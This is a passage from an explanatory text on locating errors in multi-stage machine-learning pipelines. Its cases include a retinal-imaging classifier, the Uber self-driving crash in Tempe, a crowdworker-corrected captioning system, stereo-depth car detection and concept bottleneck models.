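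Other measuring programs disagree with one another, which makes a measurement error in 15_h possible but does not show that there was one. *Concordance between SIVA, IVAN, and VAMPIRE Software Tools* compared three widely used programs on 223 photographs. For the summary width of the arteries, VAMPIRE and IVAN differed by 20.2 micrometres on average, and the difference varied a good deal from photograph to photograph. Ratios of artery width to vein width may be more robust, since an error that enlarges both by the same proportion cancels out. The review *Automated Retinal Vessel Analysis Based on Fundus Photographs* reports that one study found larger widths with SIVA than with IVAN but similar ratios.

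If the widths were right, the rule is at fault. Some healthy people presumably have a ratio of 0.64, and the pipeline would flag them even if its masks and measurements were perfect. Lowering the threshold would do more harm than good on these 30 images, because at 0.65 the pipeline still flags 15_h and already misses four of the 15 diseased eyes.

The medical basis of the rule is also not fully settled. *Retinal venular tortuosity and fractal dimension predict incident retinopathy*, a study of adults with type 2 diabetes in Edinburgh, found that people with narrower arteries were more likely to develop retinopathy, but the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers also adjusted for vascular disease and vein width. *Advances in Structural and Functional Retinal Imaging and Biomarkers for Early Detection* cites evidence that people with diabetic retinopathy have wider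 veins than other people with type 2 diabetes. A low ratio could come from narrower arteries or wider veins, so "narrow relative to the veins" doesn't by itself mean that the arteries are narrow.

Karuppannan and colleagues argue that the ability to trace errors is a better reason to use their pipeline than its accuracy. The case of 15_h supports a weaker claim. A doctor can see from the output that the decision rests on a ratio just under the threshold, and can measure the vessels again. That is more useful than an unexplained "retinopathy", but the trace didn't identify the cause of the error, and nobody repaired anything as a result. The paper contrasts the pipeline with an imagined end-to-end model that returns a probability of 0.72, but the researchers ran no such model on these images. They did compare it with VascX, which also measures vessels. At the same threshold, VascX wrongly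 flagged eight healthy eyes. At 0.62, the best threshold for its own ratio, it flagged none, not even 15_h. Since VascX computes its ratio from up to six vessels of each type, this doesn't settle the question of the widths.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the vehicle, a Volvo SUV, with an automated driving system. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the vehicle's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. Unlike the researchers with image 15_h, its investigators knew what the stages should have returned, because they knew who was on the road and where she was going.

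The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lets readers follow the system's outputs from stage to stage. Radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, supplied the raw data. One stage detected objects and classified each as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". The next predicted where each object would go. A planning stage then chose the SUV's path and speed, and special rules governed emergency braking.

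The system predicted an object's path from its recent positions and a typical goal for its class. The usual goal for a vehicle in a traffic lane was to continue along it. An object classed as "other" had no goal, and the system treated it as stationary. A pedestrian away from a crossing had no goal either, though the system could predict a path across the road from her movement if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

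Whenever the class changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions. If an object is at position p1 at time t1 and at p2 at time t2, its velocity is

v = (p2 − p1)/(t2 − t1)

and without p1 there is nothing to subtract. A person walking steadily across the road would become, at each change of class, a new object with no known movement.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
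|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between along the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
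| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

The sensors first detected the woman when the SUV was about 350 feet (107 metres) away and travelling at 44 mph. For the next four seconds, every prediction placed her outside the SUV's path. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planning stage received data describing a stationary object partly in the lane and planned to steer round it, which would have been reasonable if she had been standing still. By 1.2 seconds before impact, she was too far into the lane for that plan to work, and the system registered an emergency.

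The system still didn't brake hard. Uber had limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s², which could increase no faster than 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required exceeding these limits, the system held back any braking for one second so that it could check for a false alarm or the human operator could take over. The operator received no alert when this second began. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the SUV still couldn't avoid a collision within the limits. The system was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alarm and began a planned gradual slowdown. The SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

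The delay mattered, but even without it, the system could not have avoided the crash within its braking limits. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. To avoid the crash within those limits, the system would have had to predict her path earlier.

### Which faults lay where

The classification stage never identified the woman as a pedestrian. This fault was within a single stage, so a log of classifications would have been enough to find it.

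The system lost her earlier positions because of a rule connecting two stages, under which a new label erased the object's past movement. Changing a label from "vehicle" to "bicycle" is sensible if the new evidence favours it, and a prediction stage can reasonably use the label to guess a goal. An engineer who tested only how often the classifier named objects correctly could have missed the problem, because the number of label changes mattered as well as the number of errors. If the classifier had wrongly called her a bicycle throughout, the system would have kept a record of her walking sideways. The prediction might still have been wrong, because the goal assigned to a bicycle pointed along the lane.

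The prediction stage had a design fault in that it assigned no goal to pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally encountered people crossing this way and were trained for it. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed this foreseeable risk. No sensor or system reported a failure during the trip. In that sense the software was working as designed, and looking for a stage that departed from its specification would have missed some of the most important faults.

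Uber later changed the system to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, to allow for people crossing the road anywhere, and to brake hard without the one-second delay, even when braking could only reduce the force of an impact. In a simulation of the crash that Uber ran itself, its software from September 2018 classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This suggests that the changes together would have prevented the crash, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

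Other faults lay outside the driving software. Uber had arranged for the Volvo's own emergency braking system to be off during automated driving, because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but a British test organisation also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy on a closed course or slowed considerably.

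The human operator was meant to be the main safeguard in an emergency. She was streaming a video on her phone throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked back at the road one second before impact. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking as hard as possible at least about two seconds before impact. The software registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, so the operator had to notice the danger earlier than that to stop in time. An alert at the start of the one-second delay would have come too late.

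The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor oversight of its operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing. Uber had cut the number of people per car from two to one a few months before the crash. When it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car and added a camera that sounds a chime if the driver looks away for several seconds.

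## How can the stage that caused an error be found?

A stage can return a wrong output without causing the wrong answer. For example, the mail sorter's finder might crop the wrong corner of an envelope whose postcode is illegible anyway. To tell whether the finder caused the error, an engineer needs to know where the letter would have gone if the finder had worked. The engineer can test this directly by cropping the postcode by hand and running the rest of the pipeline again.

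### Error analysis by parts

Andrew Ng (2018), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, a handbook for engineers, calls this kind of search error analysis by parts. His example is a program that decides whether a photograph shows a Siamese cat. The first stage, a detector, finds the cat and crops the photograph to it, and the second judges the breed. An engineer can often tell which stage caused an error by looking at the crop. If it shows a pile of rocks, the second stage's output of "no Siamese cat" was correct for that crop, and the detector caused the error. An engineer who traces 90 out of 100 mistakes to the detector knows which stage to work on and has 90 bad crops to study.

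Some crops are harder to judge. The detector may cut off part of the cat but leave enough for a person to recognise the breed, and the second stage may still get it wrong. In Ng's test for such cases, the engineer draws the correct box by hand and runs the second stage on it. If the answer is still wrong, the error counts against the second stage, and otherwise against the detector. In a chain of stages A, B and C, the engineer corrects A's output first and runs B and C on the result. If that doesn't produce the right answer, the engineer corrects B's output, and if that fails too, the error counts against C.

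This test assigns every error to exactly one stage, which makes the errors easy to count. For the badly cropped cat, the choice of stage is a convention. A better second stage would also have prevented the error, and it is assigned to the detector only because the detector comes first. Ng acknowledges that the order can matter. A self-driving car may detect other cars and pedestrians in two independent stages, and correcting them in the opposite order might give slightly different results. Ng considers either result good enough to show where to work. The test assumes a known list of stages in a fixed order, which agents built on language models often lack.

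Sometimes every stage does its task at least as well as people and the system still performs badly. The two detectors may find cars and pedestrians as well as people do, and the planning stage may choose a path as well as people who receive only the detectors' outputs. Ng concludes that if people who can see the camera images choose much better paths, the design of the pipeline is at fault, because the planning stage isn't getting all the information it needs. If the lane markings are missing, for example, he would add a stage that detects them. He advises against passing the whole camera image to the planning stage, because that would make its task too complex.

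### Correcting a stage in every case

Assigning blame error by error doesn't reveal how much more accurate the system would become if one stage improved. Oracle substitution does. The engineer replaces a stage's output with the correct one in a whole set of test cases and measures how the final answers change. ("Oracle" here means a source that is always right.) If Q is the share of letters that reach the right town, the gain from stage i is

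gain(i) = Q(i corrected) − Q(nothing corrected)

The replacement output has to be correct for the input the stage actually received. If the finder crops the sender's address by mistake, a perfect digit reader would return the sender's postcode. An engineer who typed in the recipient's postcode would be correcting both stages at once, and would wrongly attribute the finder's error to the digit reader.

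Here are some invented results for the mail sorter:

| Stages corrected | Letters sent to the right town |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| Finder | 80% |
| Digit reader | 72% |
| Both | 95% |

Correcting the stages separately gains 10 and 2 points, for a total of 12, but correcting both together gains 25. The other 13 points come from letters on which both stages fail. For example, a sender may have scrawled the recipient's address and used a printed label for their own. The finder picks the label, but the digit reader would have misread the scrawl anyway, so the letter is still misrouted if only one stage is corrected. The remaining 5 letters in 100 are misrouted even when both stages are perfect, perhaps because the sender wrote an outdated postcode.

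The two stages are entangled, meaning the effect of changing one depends on the state of the other. Perfecting the digit reader alone adds just 2 points, so an engineer who looked only at the separate gains would probably ignore it. Once the finder is perfect, however, perfecting the digit reader adds 15 points.

Another approach is to correct the stages one at a time, leaving each correction in place while adding the next. Ng's lecture slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, give a made-up example of a face-recognition pipeline with 85 per cent accuracy. Perfect background removal raises accuracy to 85.1 per cent, perfect face detection to 91 and perfect location of the eyes to 95. Correcting the nose, the mouth and the final classifier raises it to 96, 97 and 100. Ng concludes that face detection and the eyes offer the most room for improvement, which follows only if the corrections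 accumulate.

Gains measured this way always add up to the total, but each stage's gain depends on when it is corrected. In the mail sorter, the total is 25 points. Correcting the finder first adds 10 points, and then correcting the digit reader adds 15. Correcting the digit reader first adds only 2 points, and then correcting the finder adds 23. So the order affects which stage appears to have more room for improvement.

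### Sharing out a joint gain

One compromise is to average over the orders. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed this rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. For the mail sorter it gives

finder: (10 + 23) / 2 = 16.5

digit reader: (15 + 2) / 2 = 8.5

and the two shares add up to 25. With more stages, the average covers every possible order, which quickly becomes expensive. Three stages require measurements of 8 combinations of corrected and uncorrected stages, and ten stages require 1,024. People may also have to supply new corrections for a later stage whenever an earlier correction changes what it receives.

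Each percentage in the table comes from changing the system and running it. The claim that perfect crops would raise accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent is therefore causal, and anyone with the same letters can check it. The Shapley shares are not the effects of repairs, since no repair raises accuracy by 16.5 points. The rule gives each stage the points it gains alone, 10 and 2, plus half of the 13 joint points, or 6.5. Nothing about the letters requires an equal division. For those 13 letters in 100, either stage's failure was enough to misdirect the letter, so there is no factual answer to how much of the error each stage caused.

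A Shapley share can still help rank stages when there are too many combinations to compare by eye. The table is more useful for deciding what to repair, because it shows that perfecting the digit reader first would be mostly wasted effort. Neither the table nor the shares show what a repair would cost or whether anyone could build a perfect finder.

### A captioning system corrected by crowdworkers

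Real pipelines rarely come with the correct output of every stage. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, paid people online to supply them. Other researchers had already replaced stages with people to measure how much each stage's imperfections cost. Nushi and colleagues focused on particular repairs that engineers might make, alone and together, and tested them on a system that writes captions for photographs. It has three stages:

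1. The visual detector lists words for the objects and activities in the photograph, with a score for each. It knows 1,000 words.
2. The language model turns the words into 500 likely captions, without access to the photograph.
3. The reranker compares these captions with the photograph and picks one.

A bad caption in this system can be hard to trace to a single stage. One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the photograph. The detector had listed "blender" with a score of only 0.57, the language model had used the word in an implausible sentence, and the reranker had selected that sentence despite the low score.

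The researchers used 1,000 photographs. Crowdworkers corrected the detector by adding missing words and removing wrong ones. They corrected the language model by marking captions that were not fluent or described something unlikely. They didn't see the photograph for this step, because the language model doesn't receive it either. They corrected the reranker by picking the best of its top ten captions. After each repair, the system ran again with the corrected outputs, and workers rated the new captions from 1 to 5. A caption counted as satisfactory if most of its raters gave it a 4 or 5.

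| Stages corrected | Satisfactory captions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

In the experiment, improving the reranker helped more than improving the detector, though the system's designers had assumed the opposite. The full set of corrections and ratings cost $1,850. The language model accounted for $900 of that, but correcting it brought the smallest gain because most captions with language mistakes had other problems too.

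The reranker's gain was large, but for 19.2 per cent of the photographs most workers said that none of the ten captions fitted, so even a perfect reranker couldn't have chosen a good one. The comparison also slightly favours the reranker, because its corrections came from people choosing the captions they thought fitted best, and people judged the final captions in much the same way. An engineer might find it harder to build a reranker that chooses as people do than a detector that produces fewer false words.

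The separate gains sum to 27.5 points, close to the joint gain of 29.1, so on average these stages interacted much less than those of the invented mail sorter. The entanglement is easier to see in the separate repairs to the detector. Correcting only the objects raised the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8 to 69.1 per cent. Correcting only the activities lowered it to 57.1 per cent, and correcting both gave 68.0, slightly less than correcting the objects alone. The drop to 57.1 amounts to seven photographs in 1,000 and could be chance, but Nushi and colleagues found a mechanism that could explain it. Given the right activity, the language model sometimes produced nonsensical captions such as "A woman holding an office".

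Crowdworkers could make these corrections because words and captions are easy to read. Nushi and colleagues state this as a condition of their method. Nobody could have used the method to settle the case of image 15_h in the retinal pipeline, because nobody knew the true widths of the vessels.

### Comparing algorithms without correct outputs

Chowdhury, Magdon-Ismail and Yener (2019), in *Quantifying error contributions of computational steps, algorithms and hyperparameter choices*, describe a method that requires correct labels only for the final answer. The engineer lists several algorithms that could do the job of each stage. For each algorithm j in stage i, a search adjusts everything else in the pipeline and finds the lowest error, E(j), that is possible with j in place. If E* is the lowest error that any combination achieves, the contribution of stage i is

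contribution(i) = average of E(j) over the algorithms in stage i − E*

Chowdhury and colleagues call this being agnostic about the stage, because the average is the error an engineer could expect from picking the stage's algorithm at random and choosing everything else well. If a stage has three candidate algorithms with lowest errors of 0.30, 0.36 and 0.48, the average is 0.38. If E* is 0.30, the stage contributes 0.38 − 0.30 = 0.08. Another stage with two candidates, at 0.30 and 0.32, has an average of 0.31 and contributes 0.01.

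They tried the method on four collections of images, two from cancer research and two of the microscopic structure of materials, each with 333 to 573 images. The pipeline had three stages. The first measured features of the image, the second compressed the list of measurements and the third classified the image. The first stage contributed the most error. Trying every combination took a long time, but a random sample of combinations gave similar results.

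Unlike oracle substitution, this method measures how much the choice among the listed algorithms matters, so the result depends on the list. If the three candidates for a stage were equally bad, the stage would contribute nothing by this formula, even if it caused every wrong answer. Adding a very poor candidate would raise the stage's calculated contribution without changing the system in use. In the experiment, the candidates for the first stage ranged from simple measures of texture to large networks trained on ordinary photographs, which may partly explain why the choice mattered so much there. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that some algorithms had larger contributions because they had more settings to try.

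The contribution also doesn't separate a stage's own errors from errors passed on from earlier stages. A longer version of the paper, *Quantifying contribution and propagation of error from computational steps* (2019), addresses this by placing simple "naive" algorithms from outside the pipeline at each stage and using them as a benchmark.

### Why improving a stage can make the system worse

Perfecting one stage doesn't always improve the final result, and in some cases it makes the result worse. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the captioning system's detector wrongly listed a computer. When crowdworkers corrected the list, the caption got worse. A teddy bear with glasses is an unlikely combination of words, so the language model wrote a caption about a person instead.

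*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, summed up the problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". During training, a model learns how much weight to give each input. If one input later changes, the best weights for the others may change too.

They give the example of an input that was badly calibrated when a later model learned to use it. The mail sorter's digit reader, for instance, might report 95 per cent confidence in readings that are right only 85 per cent of the time, and the last stage might have learned to accept anything at 95 or above and send the rest to a human operator. If an engineer then corrects the confidence figures, the same readings arrive marked 85 per cent, and the last stage sends them all to the operator, who suddenly has far more letters to sort even though the digit reader has improved.

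Some teams make the dependence worse by training a second model to correct the first model's output, and sometimes a third to correct the second's. Sculley and colleagues warn that such a chain can reach an "improvement deadlock", in which making any one model more accurate harms the system as a whole. They draw on experience of running such systems and don't measure how often this occurs.

Retraining the last stage of the mail sorter would solve the problem with the confidence figures. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) ask whether retraining is always enough. They call an update self-defeating if it improves a stage by that stage's own test but a later stage gets worse, even after engineers retrain the later stages on the new outputs.

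To explain how this can happen, they split the error of a two-stage system, beyond what is unavoidable, into three parts:

later stage's excess error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

The upstream error is the error that even the best possible second stage would make because it works from the first stage's output. The approximation error comes from the kind of model the engineers chose for the second stage, which may be too simple to make the best use of that output. The estimation error arises because the second stage learns from a limited number of examples. An update that improves the first stage by its own measure can still increase any of these three errors.

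The upstream error can rise when the first stage's test doesn't measure what the last stage needs. Suppose the last stage of the mail sorter only has to choose a regional sorting centre, and the first two digits of the postcode determine which one. A new digit reader gets each of the last two digits right 99 per cent of the time, up from 95, but its accuracy on each of the first two falls from 98 to 97. Its average accuracy per digit rises from 96.5 to 98 per cent, but more letters go to the wrong centre. Retraining the last stage can't correct errors in the first two digits that the old reader didn't make, unless the other digits happen to reveal the right ones.

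Wu and colleagues illustrate the approximation error with a first stage that places each example at a point on a plane and a second stage that can separate two classes only with a straight line. Before the first stage is improved, its positions are inaccurate, but a line separates the classes fairly well. The new positions are closer to the truth, where the boundary between the classes is curved, so the best straight line makes more mistakes. In their illustration of the estimation error, the second stage can draw curves but has only six training examples, which are too few to find the more complicated curve that the improved positions require.

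### Two errors that cancel

A stage that receives two inputs can also depend on the errors in both. Wu and colleagues show with small constructed examples that two earlier stages can make errors that offset each other, so that correcting only one removes information the later stage needs.

In the retinal pipeline, which divides artery width by vein width, two measurement errors can cancel out. An artery 14 pixels wide and a vein 20 pixels wide have a true ratio of 0.70, which is above the threshold of 0.67, so the eye passes. In a slightly blurred photograph, a program might measure both vessels as 10 per cent too wide, at 15.4 and 22 pixels, and the ratio would still be 0.70. If engineers then corrected only the artery measurement, the ratio would fall to 14/22, or about 0.64, and the pipeline would flag a healthy eye.

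A lower threshold would compensate if every photograph were blurred by the same amount, but no single threshold can if blur adds 5 per cent to the widths in one photograph and 15 per cent in another. The repaired ratio varies with the blur, and the strength of the blur can't be determined from the two widths alone.

Similar dependence can arise when one stage's target includes another's. Wu and colleagues mention advertising systems in which one model predicts whether a user will click on an advert and another predicts whether the user will buy the product. A purchase can happen only after a click, so the two models' predictions tend to be correlated, and their errors may be too.

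### A better depth estimate, worse detection

Wu and colleagues also found self-defeating improvements in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians using two cameras mounted side by side. The first stage estimates how far each point shifts between the left and right images. This shift is the disparity, and it is larger for nearby objects. A simple formula turns it into a distance:

distance = C / disparity

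where C is a constant that depends on the cameras. From the distances, the system builds a three-dimensional cloud of points, which one model searches for cars and another for pedestrians. The researchers tried two published designs for these detectors, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet.

They trained the old version of the first stage to minimise the error in distance, and the new one to minimise the error in disparity. They judged both by the error in disparity, so the new version did better when the first stage was tested alone. The detection scores below are average precision, from 0 to 100, which is higher when more of the objects are found and lower when there are more false alarms.

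| First stage | Disparity error | Cars, Point-RCNN | Cars, Frustum PointNet | Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1.28 | 39.91 | 33.64 | 34.42 | 43.02 |
| New | 1.21 | 38.75 | 32.78 | 27.64 | 43.10 |
| Perfect | 0 | 68.06 | 55.46 | 55.19 | 62.16 |

Car detection got about a point worse with both designs. The distance formula may explain why. With C = 400, an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 40 pixels, and overestimating it by one pixel puts the object at 9.8 metres. An object 40 metres away has a disparity of 10 pixels, and the same error puts it at 36.4 metres. Training on distance therefore favours accuracy for remote points, while training on disparity treats a one-pixel error the same at any distance. The new version's disparity error was lower than the old one's within 20 metres (1.21 against 1.32) but higher beyond that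 (about 1.2 against 1.1). Most cars are relatively far away, so the improvement was mainly at distances where there were fewer cars, and the upstream error in the decomposition had probably risen.

That explanation doesn't work for pedestrians, because the test counted only those within 20 metres, where the new first stage was more accurate. Wu and colleagues suspected that the detectors had learned poorly from distant pedestrians, whose point clouds had become noisier, so they retrained the detectors using only pedestrians within 20 metres. The new first stage then beat the old one, by 34.20 to 30.53 with Point-RCNN and by 46.14 to 44.10 with Frustum PointNet. This is fairly good evidence that the error came from what the later stage could learn from the new output. For Point-RCNN, however, retraining only recovered the earlier loss, since 34.20 is no better than the 34.42 it scored with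 the old first stage and the original training data.

The study covers one dataset and one pair of first stages, and its tables give no margins of error. The one-point drop for cars could easily be noise in a single comparison, though it occurred with both detectors. The 6.8-point drop in pedestrian detection is less likely to be noise.

The last row of the table is an oracle substitution. The gain from a perfect stage in such a test gives little indication of the gain from a slightly better one. Perfect disparities raised Point-RCNN's score for cars by 28 points, so an engineer would reasonably choose to work on the first stage. But an actual improvement that cut that stage's error by 5 per cent lowered the score by more than a point.

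Nushi and colleagues also suggest testing imperfect repairs by applying only some of the human corrections. In the mail sorter, an engineer could correct one bad crop in ten, chosen at random, and measure the gain. That is a more realistic target, but it assumes that a better finder would make fewer mistakes of the same kind. In the new disparity estimates, however, the mistakes had moved from near points to distant ones, and only running the whole system could show the effect.

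### Keeping stages independent

These problems arise partly from how engineers train the stages, so a different training method might prevent some of them. In a 2023 workshop paper, Modi, Kaur and colleagues, in *Towards Modular Machine Learning Pipelines*, argue that a pipeline's diagram implies a division of labour that current training methods don't enforce. The trained stages can become coupled, and improving one in isolation can then make the whole pipeline worse. Their remedy is a modularity regulariser. A regulariser is an extra term in the loss that penalises something the designer wants to avoid, in this case coupling. In outline, training then minimises

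error + μ · coupling

where the designer chooses μ, the weight of the penalty. Modi and colleagues report that their regularisers remove the coupling, so that engineers can train each stage independently of the others.

The penalty gives training a second aim to balance, so the best solution it can find will have at least as much error on the training examples as the best solution without the penalty, and often more. Without coupling, the earlier town stage could not have learned that "0001" usually means a misread 8001, and some letters that now arrive would go astray. In exchange, engineers could replace the digit reader on its own. This tradeoff is more attractive for a system whose stages change every month than for one that nobody plans to update. Modi and colleagues discuss such tradeoffs, but the paper's abstract gives no figures for them. The loss of accuracy need not be large in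 every design. *Towards Robust Deep Learning Engineering* (Menik, 2023) proposes another way of building deep-learning systems from replaceable modules and claims accuracy and efficiency comparable to those of the baseline models.

Removing coupling wouldn't prevent every self-defeating improvement. In the two-camera system, the engineers had trained the first stage on its own. Car detection suffered because they tested that stage with a measure that gave too little weight to distant points, and a penalty on coupling wouldn't change the measure. Weighting the errors by how much they matter to the detectors would have helped more. That is difficult if many later stages use the same output and need different things from it, as the car and pedestrian detectors did.

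Wu and colleagues suggest restricting the form of the outputs that stages pass to each other. If every version of the digit reader had to report calibrated confidence, so that readings marked 90 per cent were right nine times in ten, an update would disturb the last stage less. Sculley and colleagues describe a more cautious practice: later stages keep using a frozen copy of the old output until engineers have checked the new one. But the copies go out of date, and someone has to maintain several versions.

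Even checking each change separately can miss problems that the changes cause together. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a system that detects faked medical images and revises itself in rounds while in use. In one configuration, the system accepted seven changes at once in round 10, each of which was safe on its own. The balance of the detector's errors then reversed, so that it recognised 94 per cent of the real images but only 72 per cent of the fakes. Ten more rounds of revision didn't restore the earlier balance.

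Testing seven changes separately takes seven runs. Testing every pair as well takes another 21, and testing every possible combination takes 127 in total. Adding the changes one at a time and running the whole system after each takes fewer runs than testing combinations. If the result gets worse, the engineer knows which change to undo and can return to the saved previous version. But as in Ng's test, the order affects which change gets blamed, and the change that broke the system may be harmful only in combination with one added weeks before.

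## Can people correct a network through named concepts?

Engineers correct intermediate outputs to find out which stage needs work. Such a correction, after which the later stages run again, is called an intervention. Users of the finished system can also intervene to get a better answer in a single case. Concept bottleneck models make this possible by first predicting named concepts, such as "striped chest", and then computing the answer from those predictions.

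With x for the input, the model has two stages:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

The encoder g is usually a large network that returns one value for each concept. The predictor f turns these values into an answer, and is often just a weighted sum. Suppose f has to decide whether a photograph shows a certain species of bird, using a single concept c that is 1 if the chest is striped and 0 if it isn't:

score = −1 + 3c

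probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

If g misses the stripes, c is 0, the score is −1 and the probability is 0.27. A birdwatcher who notices the stripes can change c to 1, which raises the score to 2 and the probability to 0.88. The birdwatcher doesn't have to know the species or understand g. The birdwatcher can also set c to 0 for a clearly striped bird to see how much the answer depends on the stripes.

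An intervention changes what the model computes, and its effect may differ from the effect of changing the real feature that the concept describes. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might accompany severe arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling when it had missed it could still improve its prediction.

### Knees and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the design in 2020 on two tasks. The first was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten clinical signs such as bone spurs as concepts. The second was to identify 200 species of bird in CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. They compared concept models trained in different ways with a network trained end to end.

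| Training | Root-mean-square error in knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Stages trained separately | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Stages trained in sequence | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Stages trained jointly | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| End to end, without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The concept models did at least as well as the end-to-end network on the knee task and somewhat worse on the bird task. On the knee task, the concept model trained in sequence matched the end-to-end network with only about a quarter of the data.

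The researchers then simulated an expert by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten signs in each X-ray reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 of a grade. For birds, they corrected related attributes together, such as everything about wing colour. Accuracy also improved substantially, but only after several such corrections, partly because the researchers chose them at random and many were probably irrelevant to the bird.

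A simulated expert made these corrections using recorded values, which were unusually informative. Radiologists use the ten signs to grade a knee, so the correct signs nearly determine the grade. The attribute labels for birds were noisy, so the researchers had replaced them with the majority value for each species. If most crows in the data were labeled as having black wings, every crow got that label. The simulated expert therefore corrected a photograph using the typical attributes of the bird's true species, which a real birdwatcher wouldn't know. Koh and colleagues corrected only attributes of visible parts of the bird, but they still call the results optimistic.

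The training method affected how well corrections worked. On knees, the separately trained model, whose second stage had learned only from correct signs, had the lowest error once all ten signs were corrected, though it was slightly worse than the other concept models without corrections. In a jointly trained model that gave the concepts very little weight (λ = 0.01), replacing the predicted signs with the true ones slightly increased the error. Corrections also helped less when f was a weighted sum than when it was a small network, for reasons that remain unexplained. Both versions were about equally accurate before corrections.

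Using concepts also made the bird models rely less on the background. In a variant of the task, each species appeared against one kind of background in training and a different kind in testing. The end-to-end network misidentified 62.7 per cent of the birds, while the concept models misidentified between 48 and 50 per cent. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so the attribute appears against many backgrounds, and the background does little to help predict it.

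### How a true correction can mislead

The corrections that increased the knee model's error probably did so because of leakage, which is information about the answer that a concept's predicted value carries beyond the concept it is named for. Margeloiu and colleagues had found a good deal of leakage in models that had to grade knees through a single sign.

Leakage is possible because the label for a concept is yes or no, while g usually passes f a decimal number. In an invented example with four species, the list of concepts includes "striped chest" but not tail length.

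| Bird | Value for "striped chest" | Answer from f |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chest, short tail | 0.05 | Species A |
| Plain chest, long tail | 0.20 | Species B |
| Striped chest, short tail | 0.80 | Species C |
| Striped chest, long tail | 0.95 | Species D |

Every value in the table is correct when rounded to 0 or 1, so the model would score 100% on a test of concept accuracy. But training on the species has also made the decimals encode the tail length, and f has learned to use it.

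Now suppose a birdwatcher checks a photograph of species C, which the model has identified correctly. The bird's chest is striped. The birdwatcher confirms this, and the system replaces 0.80 with 1. The closest value in the table is 0.95, so f changes its answer from species C to species D, which is wrong.

If the four species are equally common, knowing whether the chest is striped provides one bit of information about the species. The value from g provides two bits, and the extra bit is the leakage. In general, a concept leaks information about the answer Y if

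I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true concept and Ĉ the predicted value. A predicted value can also contain more information about a different concept than the true concept does. Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose a separate score for each kind of leakage.

### Making the bottleneck narrower

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the usual training doesn't ensure that a concept bottleneck passes on only the concepts. Training requires each value in the bottleneck to predict its concept well enough but doesn't penalise any other information the value contains, so in the worst case a single value could encode the whole photograph.

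The researchers measured leakage by leaving some attributes off the list of concepts. A second network predicted a missing attribute, first from the true concepts alone and then with the model's internal values added. If adding the internal values made the prediction more certain, they contained information that the concepts didn't. In Shapes3D, a set of artificial images, the model classified objects by shape. Its internal values removed 18 per cent of the uncertainty about the colours of the floor and wall, and 21 per cent of the uncertainty about orientation, which was irrelevant to the task. On the bird photographs, the reduction was only 3.8 per cent, the same as for a network trained without concepts.

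Their remedy adds a penalty to the loss. Each yes-or-no concept gets a fixed target of +3 if it is present and −3 if it is absent, and the penalty grows as the internal value moves away from its target. In the invented example, every striped bird would have to score about 3, regardless of its tail. The penalty reduces

I(Z; X | C)

which is the information about the photograph X that remains in the internal value Z once the true concept C is known. The targets also make corrections simpler. Ordinary models have no defined internal value for "present", so engineers use a makeshift, such as the 95th percentile of the values seen in training.

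The table shows what share of the uncertainty about missing, task-relevant attributes the internal values removed, and how accurate the final answers were. CIFAR-10 contains photographs in ten classes, and AwA2 contains photographs of 50 kinds of animal.

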